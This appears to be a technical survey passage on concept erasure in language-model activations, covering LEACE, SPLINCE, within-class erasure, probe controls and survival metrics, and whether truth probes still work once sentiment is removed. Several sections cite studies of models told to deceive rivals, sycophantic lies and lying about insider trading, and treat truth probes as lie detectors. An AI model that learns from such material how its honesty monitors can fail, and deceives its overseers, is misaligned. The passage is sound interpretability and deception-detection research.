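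Kumar and colleagues suggest another kind of data, pairs of texts that differ only in the concept being erased. Both texts in a pair have the same truth label, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels truth. This works well for tone, since "The bridge has sadly closed" and "The bridge has happily closed" report the same fact. Such pairs are harder to make for the pleasantness of what a text describes, because changing that usually changes the fact. An eraser fitted on these pairs will also miss any form of sentiment that they don't cover.

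### Erasing within each class

A *within-class eraser* removes the difference between pleasant and unpleasant statements among true statements and among false ones separately. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* introduces one called TC-LEACE, which is ordinary LEACE with two numerical labels. The first label is zero for false statements, and for true statements it is the sentiment label z minus its average among true statements. The second label is defined the same way with true and false swapped. The resulting eraser is a single affine map that removes at most two dimensions and needs no truth labels when applied to new activations.

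In the toy model, both differences point along a, so the within-class eraser deletes only a and truth accuracy is again 94.5%. On the X-rays, the within-class eraser reduced the linear probe's loss from 0.176 to 0.042. With the facial attributes, it removed about two thirds of the loss from mixed comparisons among the most strongly correlated third of the pairs. Among the least correlated third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes an extra dimension. Averaged across all the pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

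The drawback of within-class erasure is that sentiment remains predictable across the whole dataset. In the toy model, a probe could still label sentiment correctly about 86% of the time just by detecting whether a statement is true. The check for leftover sentiment therefore has to compare true statements with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones.

The number of examples with the rarest combination of labels also limits how well the within-class eraser works. The X-ray experiment had only about 100 images with a tube and no collapsed lung for fitting each eraser. Among patients without a collapsed lung, a linear probe detected tubes slightly better after the within-class eraser (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608).

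*Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) instead fits a separate LEACE map for each value of the target label and uses the label to choose which map to apply. That may suit its purpose of hiding private attributes, but it could ruin a truth test in a way that a single map for all statements would not. Suppose the activations contain only sentiment and noise, and ρ is 0.8. True statements then average 0.8 along the sentiment direction and false ones average −0.8. The map fitted to true statements moves all of them to exactly 0.8, and the map fitted to false statements moves all of them to exactly −0.8. A linear probe could then separate true from false statements perfectly, even though the original activations did not represent truth.

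### SPLINCE

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, proposed a method now called SPLINCE, which keeps LEACE's guarantee and adds a condition to protect the target. Write v for Cov(x, z) and v_y for Cov(x, y). SPLINCE finds the matrix P that changes the activations least, on average, subject to

Pv = 0 and Pv_y = v_y

The solution is

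P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW

Here W is the whitening matrix from LEACE. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span everything perpendicular to Wv. The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span Wv_y and every direction perpendicular to both Wv and Wv_y. With binary labels, the formula reduces to the short LEACE formula with different weights w. To get these weights, SPLINCE subtracts a multiple of the truth regression's weights from the sentiment regression's weights, choosing the multiple that makes w·v_y zero.

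Preserving the covariance with truth does not restore the information that erasure removed. In the toy model, SPLINCE deletes the same direction as LEACE and puts the surviving coordinate, −0.397z + 0.496y + noise, along v_y = (1.4, 0.8). It stretches this coordinate to restore the original distance between the averages for true and false statements, but this also raises the standard deviation of the noise from 0.5 to about 4.5, and truth accuracy is still 62%.

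Holstege and colleagues prove this in general, by the same argument used to prove that LEACE and mean projection are equivalent for a retrained probe. A linear model retrained without a penalty makes identical predictions after SPLINCE, LEACE or mean projection, provided it has a unique best solution. In the X-ray study, results for retrained linear probes differed by at most 0.009 between SPLINCE and LEACE.

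SPLINCE can still help a probe that is penalized for large weights, because the probe can use a stretched direction with small weights. Holstege and colleagues selected biographies so that the labels "professor" and "male" matched in 90% of them. LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the covariance with profession, while SPLINCE kept all of it by design. A probe retrained with a tuned penalty was more accurate after SPLINCE than after LEACE on a test set without the correlation, but the advantage disappeared as the penalty approached zero.

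SPLINCE can also help when the later weights stay frozen, though it may overshoot. In one test, the researchers erased gender stereotypes about professions from the last layer of Llama 2 7B while trying to preserve factual gender, as in "waitress". A one-unit rise in the factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7 in the original model, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE, so the model relied on factual gender more after SPLINCE than it had originally. A similar effect in a frozen truth probe could make the truth signal look stronger than it was.

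*Operational Abstractions* trains a small neural network to separate the target from the concept before erasure. On photographs of birds, where the species and the background agreed in 95% of the training images, this raised accuracy after LEACE in the worst of the four species-background cells from 13.7% to 74.5%. The method took about 47 seconds, compared with 0.03 for LEACE alone. However, a linear probe on the original activations reached only 56.5%, so the network had made the species easier to read. That is useful for building a classifier, but a truth test has to measure what the original activations contain.

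### When the labels coincide

If every true statement is pleasant and every false one unpleasant, z and y are the same number, and the toy model becomes

x = z(a + b) + noise

The data contain no information about a and b separately. LEACE deletes a + b and reduces truth accuracy to 50%, which suggests that the probe relied entirely on sentiment. The within-class eraser removes nothing, because neither class contains both pleasant and unpleasant statements to compare, so truth appears completely independent of sentiment. The data support neither conclusion. SPLINCE has no solution because it would have to send the same vector both to zero and to itself. Reweighting also fails, because some combinations of truth and sentiment have no examples to weight.

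*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example from grammar. Suppose a model uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Even after someone deletes exactly the right direction for grammatical number, the choice of verb still reveals the number. The only projection that removes all information about number also removes the verb.

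One way to deal with the correlation is to build combinations that the data lack. In a test on grammatical number, the part of one activation that lies along the candidate direction is joined to the rest of an unrelated activation, and the measurement is how well the model's next-word predictions can then be used to predict number. This requires identifying the concept from a single word, which is easy for "walk" and "walks" but much harder for truth. The combined activations may also be unlike anything the model normally produces. For truth and morality, it is usually more practical to write the missing statements, such as unpleasant truths and pleasant falsehoods, and collect new activations.

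## Measuring how much of the target survives

The test compares how well a probe can read truth from the activations before and after sentiment is erased. A probe trained on the wrong statements can make sentiment look erased when it isn't. Also, if the truth score starts near its maximum, it may barely drop even when the activations lose much of their information about truth.

### Splitting the data

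The experimenter first divides the topics into three parts and then works through five steps.

1. Fit the sentiment eraser on part one and leave it unchanged afterwards.
2. Apply it to parts two and three.
3. Train a new linear sentiment probe on part two and test it on part three. It should do no better than a constant guess.
4. Train a new truth probe on part two and test it on part three. Do the same with the original activations of the same statements.
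5. Repeat the procedure with control erasures that should leave truth alone.

All versions of a topic have to stay on the same side of the train/test split. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used examples that came in pairs with opposite labels. When a random split separated the members of a pair, a probe's accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far below chance, because each test item was nearly a copy of a training item with the other label. Keeping the pairs together raised the accuracy to 0.56. Separating a statement about penicillin from its negation could cause the same problem.

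In step 3, the sentiment probe will rarely score exactly at chance, because the eraser estimates the class averages with some error. On face photographs, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* got an AUROC of exactly 0.5 from linear probes trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser, but 0.538 to 0.554 on new data. Shuffling the labels and rerunning the probe many times shows how far from chance a score can fall by luck. The same study used shuffled labels to set the margin for its within-class probes at 0.023 for the photographs and 0.0785 for the much smaller X-ray dataset.

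A sentiment probe that reliably scores below chance also shows that erasure failed, because reversing its answers would put it above chance. *MANCE* therefore chooses between erasers by how far the probe's score is from chance in either direction. The experimenter should also run step 3 separately on true and false statements to catch conditional leakage. If sentiment is still readable, the truth probe in step 4 may be using what is left of it.

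### The Utility dataset experiment

An experiment from the summer of 2023 showed why part two has to be separate from part one. It used Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat and the Utility dataset, which contains pairs of short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other. In one pair, somebody forgets a virus-proof mask when visiting a nursing home or, in the more pleasant version, a pet store. The researchers used several methods to find a pleasantness direction and tested each direction in three ways.

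The first test was classification, or picking the more pleasant scenario of a pair. Logistic regression was right about 83% of the time. The difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate", which needs no training data, was right about 78% of the time, and even random directions reached about 60% in later layers. The second test was steering, in which the researchers added each direction to the activations while the model continued 500 sentence openings. Most directions made the continuations more positive or negative as intended, but in later layers the logistic regression direction worked much worse than the others.

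The third test, removal, involved projecting out each direction and training a new classifier. Deleting the logistic regression direction or "Love" minus "Hate" made no visible difference. Only the difference of means and the first principal component of the differences within pairs removed much. The best direction for reading pleasantness was therefore among the least effective to remove, much as in the first round of INLP.

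Even the good removals looked more complete than they were when they were checked with the data used to fit the eraser. After LEACE or the difference of means was fitted on half of the roughly 13,700 training pairs, a classifier trained on the same half performed at chance. A classifier trained on the other half did better than chance, so some information about pleasantness had survived.

### Frozen and refitted probes

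A frozen truth probe keeps the weights it learned before the erasure. Its score shows whether that probe, which may already be in use as a lie detector, depended on what the eraser removed. A refitted probe learns new weights from the erased activations, so its score shows whether truth is still linearly readable.

Deleting the direction a probe reads can lower a model's task accuracy without lowering a refitted probe's score. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small models on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, then deleted the direction that a probe used to read the answer. On the bracket task, the models lost close to a third of their accuracy. Yet in the Transformer (the architecture behind most language models), a refitted probe scored 1.000 before and after the deletion. Jiang explains this with an activation that stores the same label twice, h = (y, y).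 Deleting the first coordinate disables a probe that reads it, but a new probe can read the second.

A frozen probe's score also depends on the choice of eraser. In the toy model without noise, suppose a probe meant to detect truth reads only the first coordinate, z + 0.6y. LEACE changes the probe's output to 0.6y, so the frozen probe classifies truth perfectly. Mean projection changes the output to zero, so the frozen probe can only guess. A refitted probe classifies truth perfectly after either eraser.

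| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Stays high | The original probe made little use of linear sentiment |
| Falls | Stays high | The original probe used what the eraser removed, but truth is readable without it |
| Falls | Falls | The eraser removed information about truth, or the original probe read only sentiment |
| Stays high | Falls | Something probably went wrong in the refitting, since the new probe could have copied the old weights |

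### When a truth label coincides with another label

Neither score means much if the probe's label coincided with something else during training. Jayabahu's September 2026 study of perfect aliasing examines this problem. In the study, a model tells an ally the true value of a secret bit and tells a rival the opposite. In the main version, the prompt sets a new code for each trial, such as "L" for 0 and "K" for 1, so that the letter the model has to write doesn't reveal the bit.

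A truth probe trained only on ally trials is also a probe for the prescribed answer, which is the answer the game's rules require. The two labels are opposite on every rival trial, so the probe's AUROCs for them add up to one there. Averaged over three training runs of a Gemma-2-9B model, its AUROC on rival trials was 0.006 for truth and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for truth, but it had about twice as many training examples (roughly 700 against 350), so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The prompt also contains the bit, so the probe may have been detecting a retained copy of it.

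In another experiment, Jayabahu used 14 wordings of an instruction telling Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals. Probes refitted to the ally trials for each wording scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. A single frozen probe, trained on ally trials with a fifteenth wording, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials, so ordinary validation couldn't have distinguished them.

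Freezing a probe isn't always better, however. Jayabahu also took probes trained on prompts that stated the bit and applied them to prompts from which a Gemma model had to infer it. The frozen probes scored as low as 0.282, while refitted ones reached 1.000.

In a sentiment experiment, pleasant truths and unpleasant falsehoods are the equivalent of the ally trials, so both the training and test data also need unpleasant truths and pleasant falsehoods.

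### Controls

Deleting any set of directions can lower a score, especially a large set. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) therefore compared INLP with deleting the same number of random directions. Matching the number mattered in Jiang's bracket-tracking Transformer, whose activations have 128 coordinates. Deleting 32 directions found by INLP removed 83% of the model's above-chance accuracy, while deleting 32 random directions removed 4%. With 100 directions, the losses were 93% and 59%, so much of the damage did not depend on which directions were deleted. In the BERT experiment by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, LEACE did far more damage than random deletion. BERT predicted 71.0% of words correctly after LEACE erased fine part of speech, compared with 94.0% after equally many random deletions.

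A random-direction control needs many draws. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that results differed so much between draws that a lucky one could support a false claim that a feature is irrelevant. Averaging over many draws solves that problem, but each random direction still captures too little of the variation in the activations to be a fair control for LEACE. Jiang's stricter control used random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction. Fitting LEACE to shuffled sentiment labels should work similarly, because two random groups of texts tend to differ most along the directions in which activations vary most.

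Another control erases an unrelated concept, such as whether a statement is formal or casual, to test whether removing any prominent concept would have lowered the truth score. The concept should be uncorrelated with truth and about as easy to read from the activations as sentiment. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) erased concepts such as negation from BERT and checked whether the effects were specific to the tasks that should depend on them. They were in 8 of 11 checks. *MANCE* instead trains probes for a control concept before and after the main erasure and compares erasers at the same level of collateral damage.

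Scoring truth separately among pleasant and unpleasant statements rules out a probe that has learned only sentiment, because such a probe would score 0.5 in both groups. It doesn't rule out a probe that has learned a mixture of truth and sentiment. The toy probe that reads z + 0.6y ranks every truth above every falsehood within each sentiment class, so its AUROC is 1 in both. It fails only when ranking unpleasant truths against pleasant falsehoods. This comparison is the hardest for a probe that relies on sentiment, so it is worth reporting separately.

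A stricter test is to train the truth probe only on pleasant statements and test it on unpleasant ones. Neuroscientists use the same design to test whether a code generalises. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (2023) trained a decoder to tell high-value from low-value options presented on the left, then tested it on options presented on the right. If the truth probe scores well on the unpleasant statements, it can't have learned unrelated cues for pleasant and unpleasant statements.

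Accuracy can mislead in this test because the cut-off may shift. In the toy model before erasure, a difference-of-means probe trained on pleasant statements scores the true ones 1.6 and the false ones −0.4 (using weights of length 1), so its cut-off is 0.6. Unpleasant truths score 0.4 and unpleasant falsehoods −1.6. The probe therefore classifies them all as false and gets 50% accuracy, even though every truth scores above every falsehood, giving an AUROC of 1. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports this problem in practice with probes for kinds of moral content, such as loyalty and authority. Some of these probes, which were trained on plain sentences, were close to chance at classifying longer stories about dilemmas. But when the researchers compared each moral text with its neutral partner, which needs no cut-off, the same probes ranked more than 95%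 of pairs correctly.

### The survival ratio

The *survival ratio* is the share of a probe's above-chance score that remains after an erasure:

survival = (score after − chance) / (score before − chance)

In an invented experiment with a balanced test set, a truth probe has an accuracy of 0.95 on the original activations. A refitted probe scores 0.86 after sentiment erasure and 0.94 after the erasure of a random subspace of equal rank. The survival ratios are 0.36/0.45 = 80% and 0.44/0.45 = 98%. Sentiment erasure therefore lowers accuracy more than random erasure does, but most of the above-chance accuracy survives.

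Part of the loss could come from correlated labels, so it doesn't show that truth is "20% sentiment" in this model. The experimenter should compare the loss with what the correlation predicts. The random erasure added only four errors on 400 test statements, which could easily be chance. Statements on the same topic aren't independent, so the best way to get an error range is to resample whole topics and recompute the ratio each time. The ratio is also unstable when the original score is poor. A fall from 0.55 to 0.53 means almost nothing, but it gives a survival of 60%.

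Chance may be too low a baseline for judging a probe. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes measuring from a floor, the score a classifier can reach from simple features of the text without access to the model. For the true and false statements that Marks and Tegmark published, Garg used counts of short sequences of letters and words. The floor was near chance for most of the datasets but reached 0.97 to 0.99 on two that compare the sizes of numbers, so a high probe score on those two shows little. When Garg trained the text classifier on those two datasets and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97.

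If the floor in the invented experiment were 0.70, survival would be 0.16/0.25 = 64% after sentiment erasure and 96% after random erasure. Garg recommends choosing the floor's features before looking at any probe scores, because a different choice can change the conclusion.

### Why near-perfect scores hide losses

Accuracy changes only when statements cross the cut-off, so if true and false statements are far apart, an eraser can move them much closer together with little effect on accuracy. Suppose again that their scores follow normal distributions with equal spread and averages Δ standard deviations apart. The AUROC is Φ(Δ/√2), and the best accuracy is Φ(Δ/2). If erasure halves Δ from 8 to 4, accuracy falls only from 99.997% to 97.7%, and AUROC from 1.000 to 0.998. Log loss, which penalises uncertain predictions as well as wrong ones, rises from about 0.0001 to 0.06.

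The invented experiment has the same problem to a lesser degree. This table gives the other measures that the experiment's accuracies imply under the same assumption. For log loss, survival is the share of the improvement over a constant guess that remains after erasure, where a constant guess has a loss of 0.693.

| Measure | Before | Sentiment erased | Random subspace erased | Survival, sentiment | Survival, random |
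|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 80% | 98% |
| AUROC | 0.990 | 0.937 | 0.986 | 89% | 99% |
| Log loss | 0.127 | 0.321 | 0.151 | 66% | 96% |
| Separation Δ | 3.29 | 2.16 | 3.11 | 66% | 95% |

The same erasure leaves between 66% and 89% of the truth signal, depending on the measure. A paper that reported only AUROC would make the loss look a third as large as one that reported only Δ. No single measure is correct, so it is best to report log loss or Δ alongside accuracy and AUROC. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) argues on theoretical grounds that log loss is the sounder measure of what a representation contains, and proposes the margin between classes as a measure of the representation's quality. With frozen probes, however, log loss can rise merely because the erasure changed the scale of the scores, a change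 that doesn't affect Δ.

Probe accuracy can miss how hard a label is to learn from activations. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict either a word's real part of speech or a tag assigned to that word at random. At the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). They then measured *code length*, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. One way to compute it is to train the probe on a small portion of the data, add its log loss on the next portion to a running total, retrain on all the data so far, and repeat until the data runs out. A probe that needs many examples to learn a label therefore gets a long code. The random tags took 302 kilobits and the real ones 173. After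 sentiment is erased, a truth probe might reach its old accuracy but need far more examples to do so, and a longer code would show this.

High scores also make it harder to choose a layer. In Jiang's bracket task, probes scored exactly 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers, so the "best" layer was a matter of luck. In one four-layer model it was sometimes the third layer and sometimes the fourth. Deleting the probe's direction at one of these layers reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 12% to 14%, while deleting it at the other did not reduce it at all. Jiang therefore takes the earliest layer at which the probe's accuracy is within half a percentage point of the maximum.

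## Results for truth

No published study seems to have erased sentiment from a language model's activations and then trained a new truth probe on what was left. The evidence about truth is therefore indirect and comes mostly from experiments that removed some other concept and from tests of truth probes on unfamiliar kinds of statements.

### Erasing one kind of truth at a time

The closest experiment is by Ying and colleagues, who erased one kind of truth at a time from activations in Llama 3.3 70B and checked whether the other kinds were still readable. They used about 1,200 statements each for definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction, half of them true. A model wrote the statements and the researchers filtered them by hand. For ethics, they took 4,000 short descriptions of actions from an existing dataset and had the assistant answer "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". They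 also collected several kinds of lie, including sycophantic lies in which the model gave up its own answer to a science question because a user who claimed to be an expert preferred another.

Before erasure, a probe trained on one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four but scored only about 0.55 AUROC on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them, so the activations contained a general truth signal that probes trained on narrower datasets did not isolate.

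The researchers then used LEACE to erase one kind of truth and trained new probes on every dataset. The AUROC for the erased kind fell to about 0.5, while new probes for the other kinds still scored almost perfectly. The lines along which true and false statements differ must therefore be at least partly different across the five datasets. If they were the same, erasing one kind of truth would have erased them all.

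However, the new probes were less general than the old ones. Depending on which kind of truth had been erased, a probe trained on one remaining kind might still work on a second but fail completely on a third. In a simple model that the researchers fitted to all the successes and failures, most of the truth signal came from directions shared by three to six datasets. A sentiment experiment should therefore test new truth probes on unfamiliar kinds of statement as well as the kind used for training.

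These results give some reason to expect the truth signal to survive erasing sentiment. Truth about fiction presumably has more in common with truth about definitions than with pleasantness, so erasing pleasantness should damage the truth signal less than erasing one kind of truth damages the other. But AUROC can stay near-perfect even after a large loss, so the remaining truth signal may be weaker than the scores suggest.

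A bigger difference between the two experiments is that only the sentiment experiment can have correlated labels. Each statement in the study belonged to one dataset, so no statement had both a "definition" label and a "fiction" label. In a sentiment experiment, every statement has both a truth label and a sentiment label, and if the two are correlated, the eraser also removes some information about truth.

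The study also didn't measure sentiment. Pleasantness can't explain all of its results, since "99 < 100" is no more pleasant than "99 < 90", and probes trained on logic also worked on ethics. The wording of the statements is a more serious concern. The researchers produced some of the false statements by adding "not" to true ones, so "not" was probably more common among the false statements. Erasing sentiment might also partly erase negation, and truth scores could then fall because the probes could rely less on "not" as a clue.

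The missing test would be fairly easy to add to this design. Someone would need to rate the existing statements for sentiment, write more emotional ones where the ratings hardly vary, and fit one more eraser.

### General and specific truth directions

Ying and colleagues developed Stratified INLP to separate general truth directions from those that work on only one dataset. In the first stage, they ran INLP on all the datasets together and removed five directions, then removed three shared by definitions, facts, logic and fiction, and six shared by definitions, facts and fiction. In the second stage, they ran INLP on each dataset separately, extracting four directions each time. The paper is inconsistent about these counts, and an appendix gives the first-stage sequence as five, three, four and ten.

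The first general direction had an accuracy of 0.85 on logic and 1.00 on a test in which a model lies about insider trading, and its accuracies on the other datasets were in between. Each direction from the second stage was accurate on its own dataset and close to chance on most others.

Ying and colleagues describe these second-stage directions as domain-specific truth. They may be right, but a confounder would produce the same result. If the true statements in one dataset were more cheerful than the false ones, a direction for cheerfulness would predict truth only in that dataset. INLP can't distinguish the two cases, because it selects directions only by how well they predict the label.

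Steering provides some evidence that the model uses the specific directions. The researchers took 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added truth directions to layer 15 of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and measured the change in the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities. The specific directions raised it by 0.05 on average, increasing the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, reducing those odds by about 7%.

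These effects are small, and the sycophancy direction was even more harmful than the general one. The researchers suspect that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy. Still, the direction that was best for reading truth across datasets didn't help the model answer correctly. Likewise, a truth probe that still works after sentiment is erased would show that truth can be read from the activations, but not that the model relies on it.

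The study also offers a cheap check to run before erasing anything. The usual way to compare two probes is to take the cosine between their weight vectors, but this predicted only 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets. A version that takes the covariance of the activations into account predicted 98%:

similarity = (w₁ᵀΣw₂) / √((w₁ᵀΣw₁)(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, so the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores. In the toy model with balanced labels and no noise, the sentiment probe has weights (1, −0.75) and the truth probe has weights (0, 1). Their scores are z and 0.8y, which are uncorrelated, even though the cosine between the weights is −0.6, which suggests a strong overlap. An experimenter with balanced data can compute this correlation for real sentiment and truth probes. A value far from zero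 would be an early warning that the truth probe responds to sentiment.

### Why a new probe usually finds truth

A refitted probe has many ways to recover truth after an edit. This became clear from work on *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a method that looks for truth without labels. CCS takes a question with two opposite answers and trains a probe to give each answer a probability of being correct, p⁺ and p⁻. It minimises

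(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes the two probabilities for not adding up to one, and the second penalizes giving both answers a probability of one half.

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a 2023 blog post, ran CCS repeatedly and required each new probe to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. In UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%, and accuracy declined only slightly over 20 rounds. But projecting out a single direction, the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, reduced the accuracy of even supervised probes to about 50%.

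Deleting one probe's direction leaves many others that can still be used to predict truth. As with INLP, though, the 20 probes don't show that the model stores 20 separate copies of truth.

A refitted probe could therefore score well after sentiment erasure even if the original probe relied heavily on sentiment. The frozen probe's score is better evidence of how much the original probe relied on it.

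Sentiment is just as hard to remove by deleting one arbitrary direction. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) built a valence direction from paraphrases of nine emotional stories and projected it out of activations in Qwen3-4B. A retrained sentiment probe then scored 0.907 on film reviews, down from 0.909. If a truth probe kept its score after this deletion, that would be little evidence that the probe works without sentiment, because nearly all the sentiment would still be there.

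### Removing a distraction first

CCS, like other methods that work without labels, can easily pick up a prominent feature instead of truth. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) describes a method meant to remove such features before CCS is run. The method averages the activations for the two answers to each question and clusters these averages. Within each cluster, it then rescales the activations to have mean zero and equal spread, treating the two answers separately. Prompts that share a prominent feature should end up in the same cluster, where the rescaling removes much of the feature's effect. One answer in each pair is right and the other wrong, so averaging their activations should cancel the truth signal and keep the clusters from forming around it.

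The table gives accuracies for the Mistral-7B model. In the first two tests, the prompt asked whether a film review was positive or negative. One added a random word to the prompt, and the other added a randomly chosen opinion from a fictional expert, Alice. The third test used true and false claims with no added distraction.

| Test | CCS | CCS after cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
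| Random word | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| True and false claims | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The experiment in the second row shows that removing one person's verdict on a review can make the review's own sentiment easier to find. This row seems the most relevant to sentiment because Alice calls each review "positive" or "negative", but the probe's target was also sentiment, so the result doesn't show that factual truth becomes easier to find. The gain also depended on the method, since an alternative to CCS based on principal components improved only from 0.68 to 0.69 on the same test.

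Cluster normalisation made almost no difference in the third row, which involves factual truth. Laurito and colleagues attribute this to the claims containing no strong distraction to remove. The result is mildly reassuring because the procedure did not harm the truth results, but nobody checked whether the clusters separated pleasant claims from unpleasant ones.

Training a probe on data that breaks the link between truth and a confounder may work better than removing the confounder afterwards. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight published probes for truth, lies or deception on three confounders: whether an answer followed instructions, how likely the model was to produce it, and whether a character played by the model believed it. Every probe failed at least one test. The researchers then trained a new linear probe on simple facts, plus examples where the correct answer broke an instruction.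 It passed all three tests, including the two that the extra examples didn't target. The study didn't test sentiment, but adding unpleasant truths and pleasant falsehoods to the training data should work in the same way.

### What negation does to truth probes

Negation is the best-studied case of a truth probe that learns a mixture. Earlier researchers had found that probes trained on affirmative statements, such as "Paris is in France", often failed on negated ones. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Their model of an activation is

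x = μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P + noise

where μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and form, t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-sensitive one, which reverses under negation. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" have the same value of τp, so t_P tracks something like whether Paris and France belong together, regardless of the word "not".

True and false affirmative statements differ along t_G + t_P, and negated ones differ along t_G − t_P. Suppose a difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements uses the weights t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the gap between its average scores for true and false is then

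2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The probe works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P. If they are equally long, it does no better than chance, and if t_P is longer, it classifies true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

All three cases seem to occur in the same model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. By layer 4 the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. By the middle of the model, the general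 direction dominated and the probes worked on negated statements too.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that not every model has a consistent truth direction, and that whether a model has one is closely related to its capability. Even a well-trained probe can therefore fail on negated statements because the model lacks a consistent truth direction.

Training on both affirmative and negated statements is enough to find a general truth direction where one exists. *Truth is Universal* describes a classifier built this way that detected 95% of lies that models told in realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a general truth direction in Qwen3-32B using statements about cities, Spanish–English translations, and negated versions of both. It scored between 0.94 and 1.00 AUROC on new statements when applied unchanged to 15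 models.

Sentiment could cause the same kind of mixture. Add a sentiment-sensitive truth direction t_S to the toy model, so that

x = z·a + y·t_G + yz·t_S + noise

A truth probe trained only on pleasant statements would learn t_G + t_S, and could misclassify nearly every unpleasant statement if t_S were longer than t_G.

LEACE would not remove this problem. With four equally common kinds of statement, the product yz has zero covariance with the sentiment label z, so LEACE deletes a but leaves t_S as conditional leakage. Balanced training data solves the problem for the truth probe, because the t_S terms cancel when the probe compares all true statements with all false ones. Training on pleasant statements and testing on unpleasant ones would show how large t_S is.

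### Lies about liking someone

An informal experiment suggests that this can happen with emotional statements. The blogger philosophybear used a public database in which 80 people each described someone they liked and someone they disliked, once honestly and once dishonestly, so the transcripts cover every combination of truth and expressed sentiment. The activations came from the middle layer of Ministral-3-8B, averaged over each transcript.

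The blogger trained one probe on the positive descriptions and another on the negative ones, keeping each speaker's statements together when splitting the data. The two probes correctly classified 238 of 318 statements, or 75%, compared with 52% for people who watched the original videos. Counting words gave 67%, so a large part of the signal was fairly superficial.

Each probe did significantly worse than chance when the blogger tested it on descriptions of the opposite sentiment. Along the main direction of variation, honest praise was the most positive, followed by dishonest praise, dishonest criticism and honest criticism. The probes seem to have detected how warmly the speakers really felt, and warmer feelings tended to go with honesty in the positive descriptions but with lying in the negative ones.

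If we give the four groups the positions 3, 1, −1 and −3, the position of a statement is 2z + yz. Honest and dishonest statements then both average zero, so a single linear truth probe trained on all four groups would find nothing along this line. Separate probes for praise and criticism would still seem to detect lies. Showing that truth is readable within each sentiment class therefore doesn't rule out that the probes rely on sentiment, which also varies within the classes and can predict truth in opposite directions.

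The experiment was limited to one model and fewer than 320 statements, and the task was to detect other people's lies. The model had no way of knowing whom the speakers actually liked, so the result provides little evidence about how it represents facts it knows.

### What to expect when someone runs the test

For neutral facts, erasing sentiment will probably remove very little of the truth signal. *Social Priors* trained its probes on statements about cities and translations, where sentiment hardly varies and so can't have helped much. Representing truth can also help a model make predictions for reasons unrelated to sentiment. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) trained models on an artificial language of subjects and attributes, in which a true statement was usually followed by another true one, so identifying whether the first was true helped predict the second.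 The models developed a linear truth signal even though the language contained no pleasant or unpleasant words.

Erasing sentiment should lower a truth probe's AUROC only slightly, even if the truth and sentiment directions overlap substantially. Suppose true and false statements are four standard deviations apart, the noise is the same in every direction, and the sentiment direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the direction that separates them. Deleting the sentiment direction leaves 80% of the separation, and AUROC falls from 0.998 to 0.988. A much larger drop on neutral facts would suggest that the eraser had also removed something besides sentiment, most likely negation or the general verdict that Lu and colleagues found in prompts asking for a judgment.

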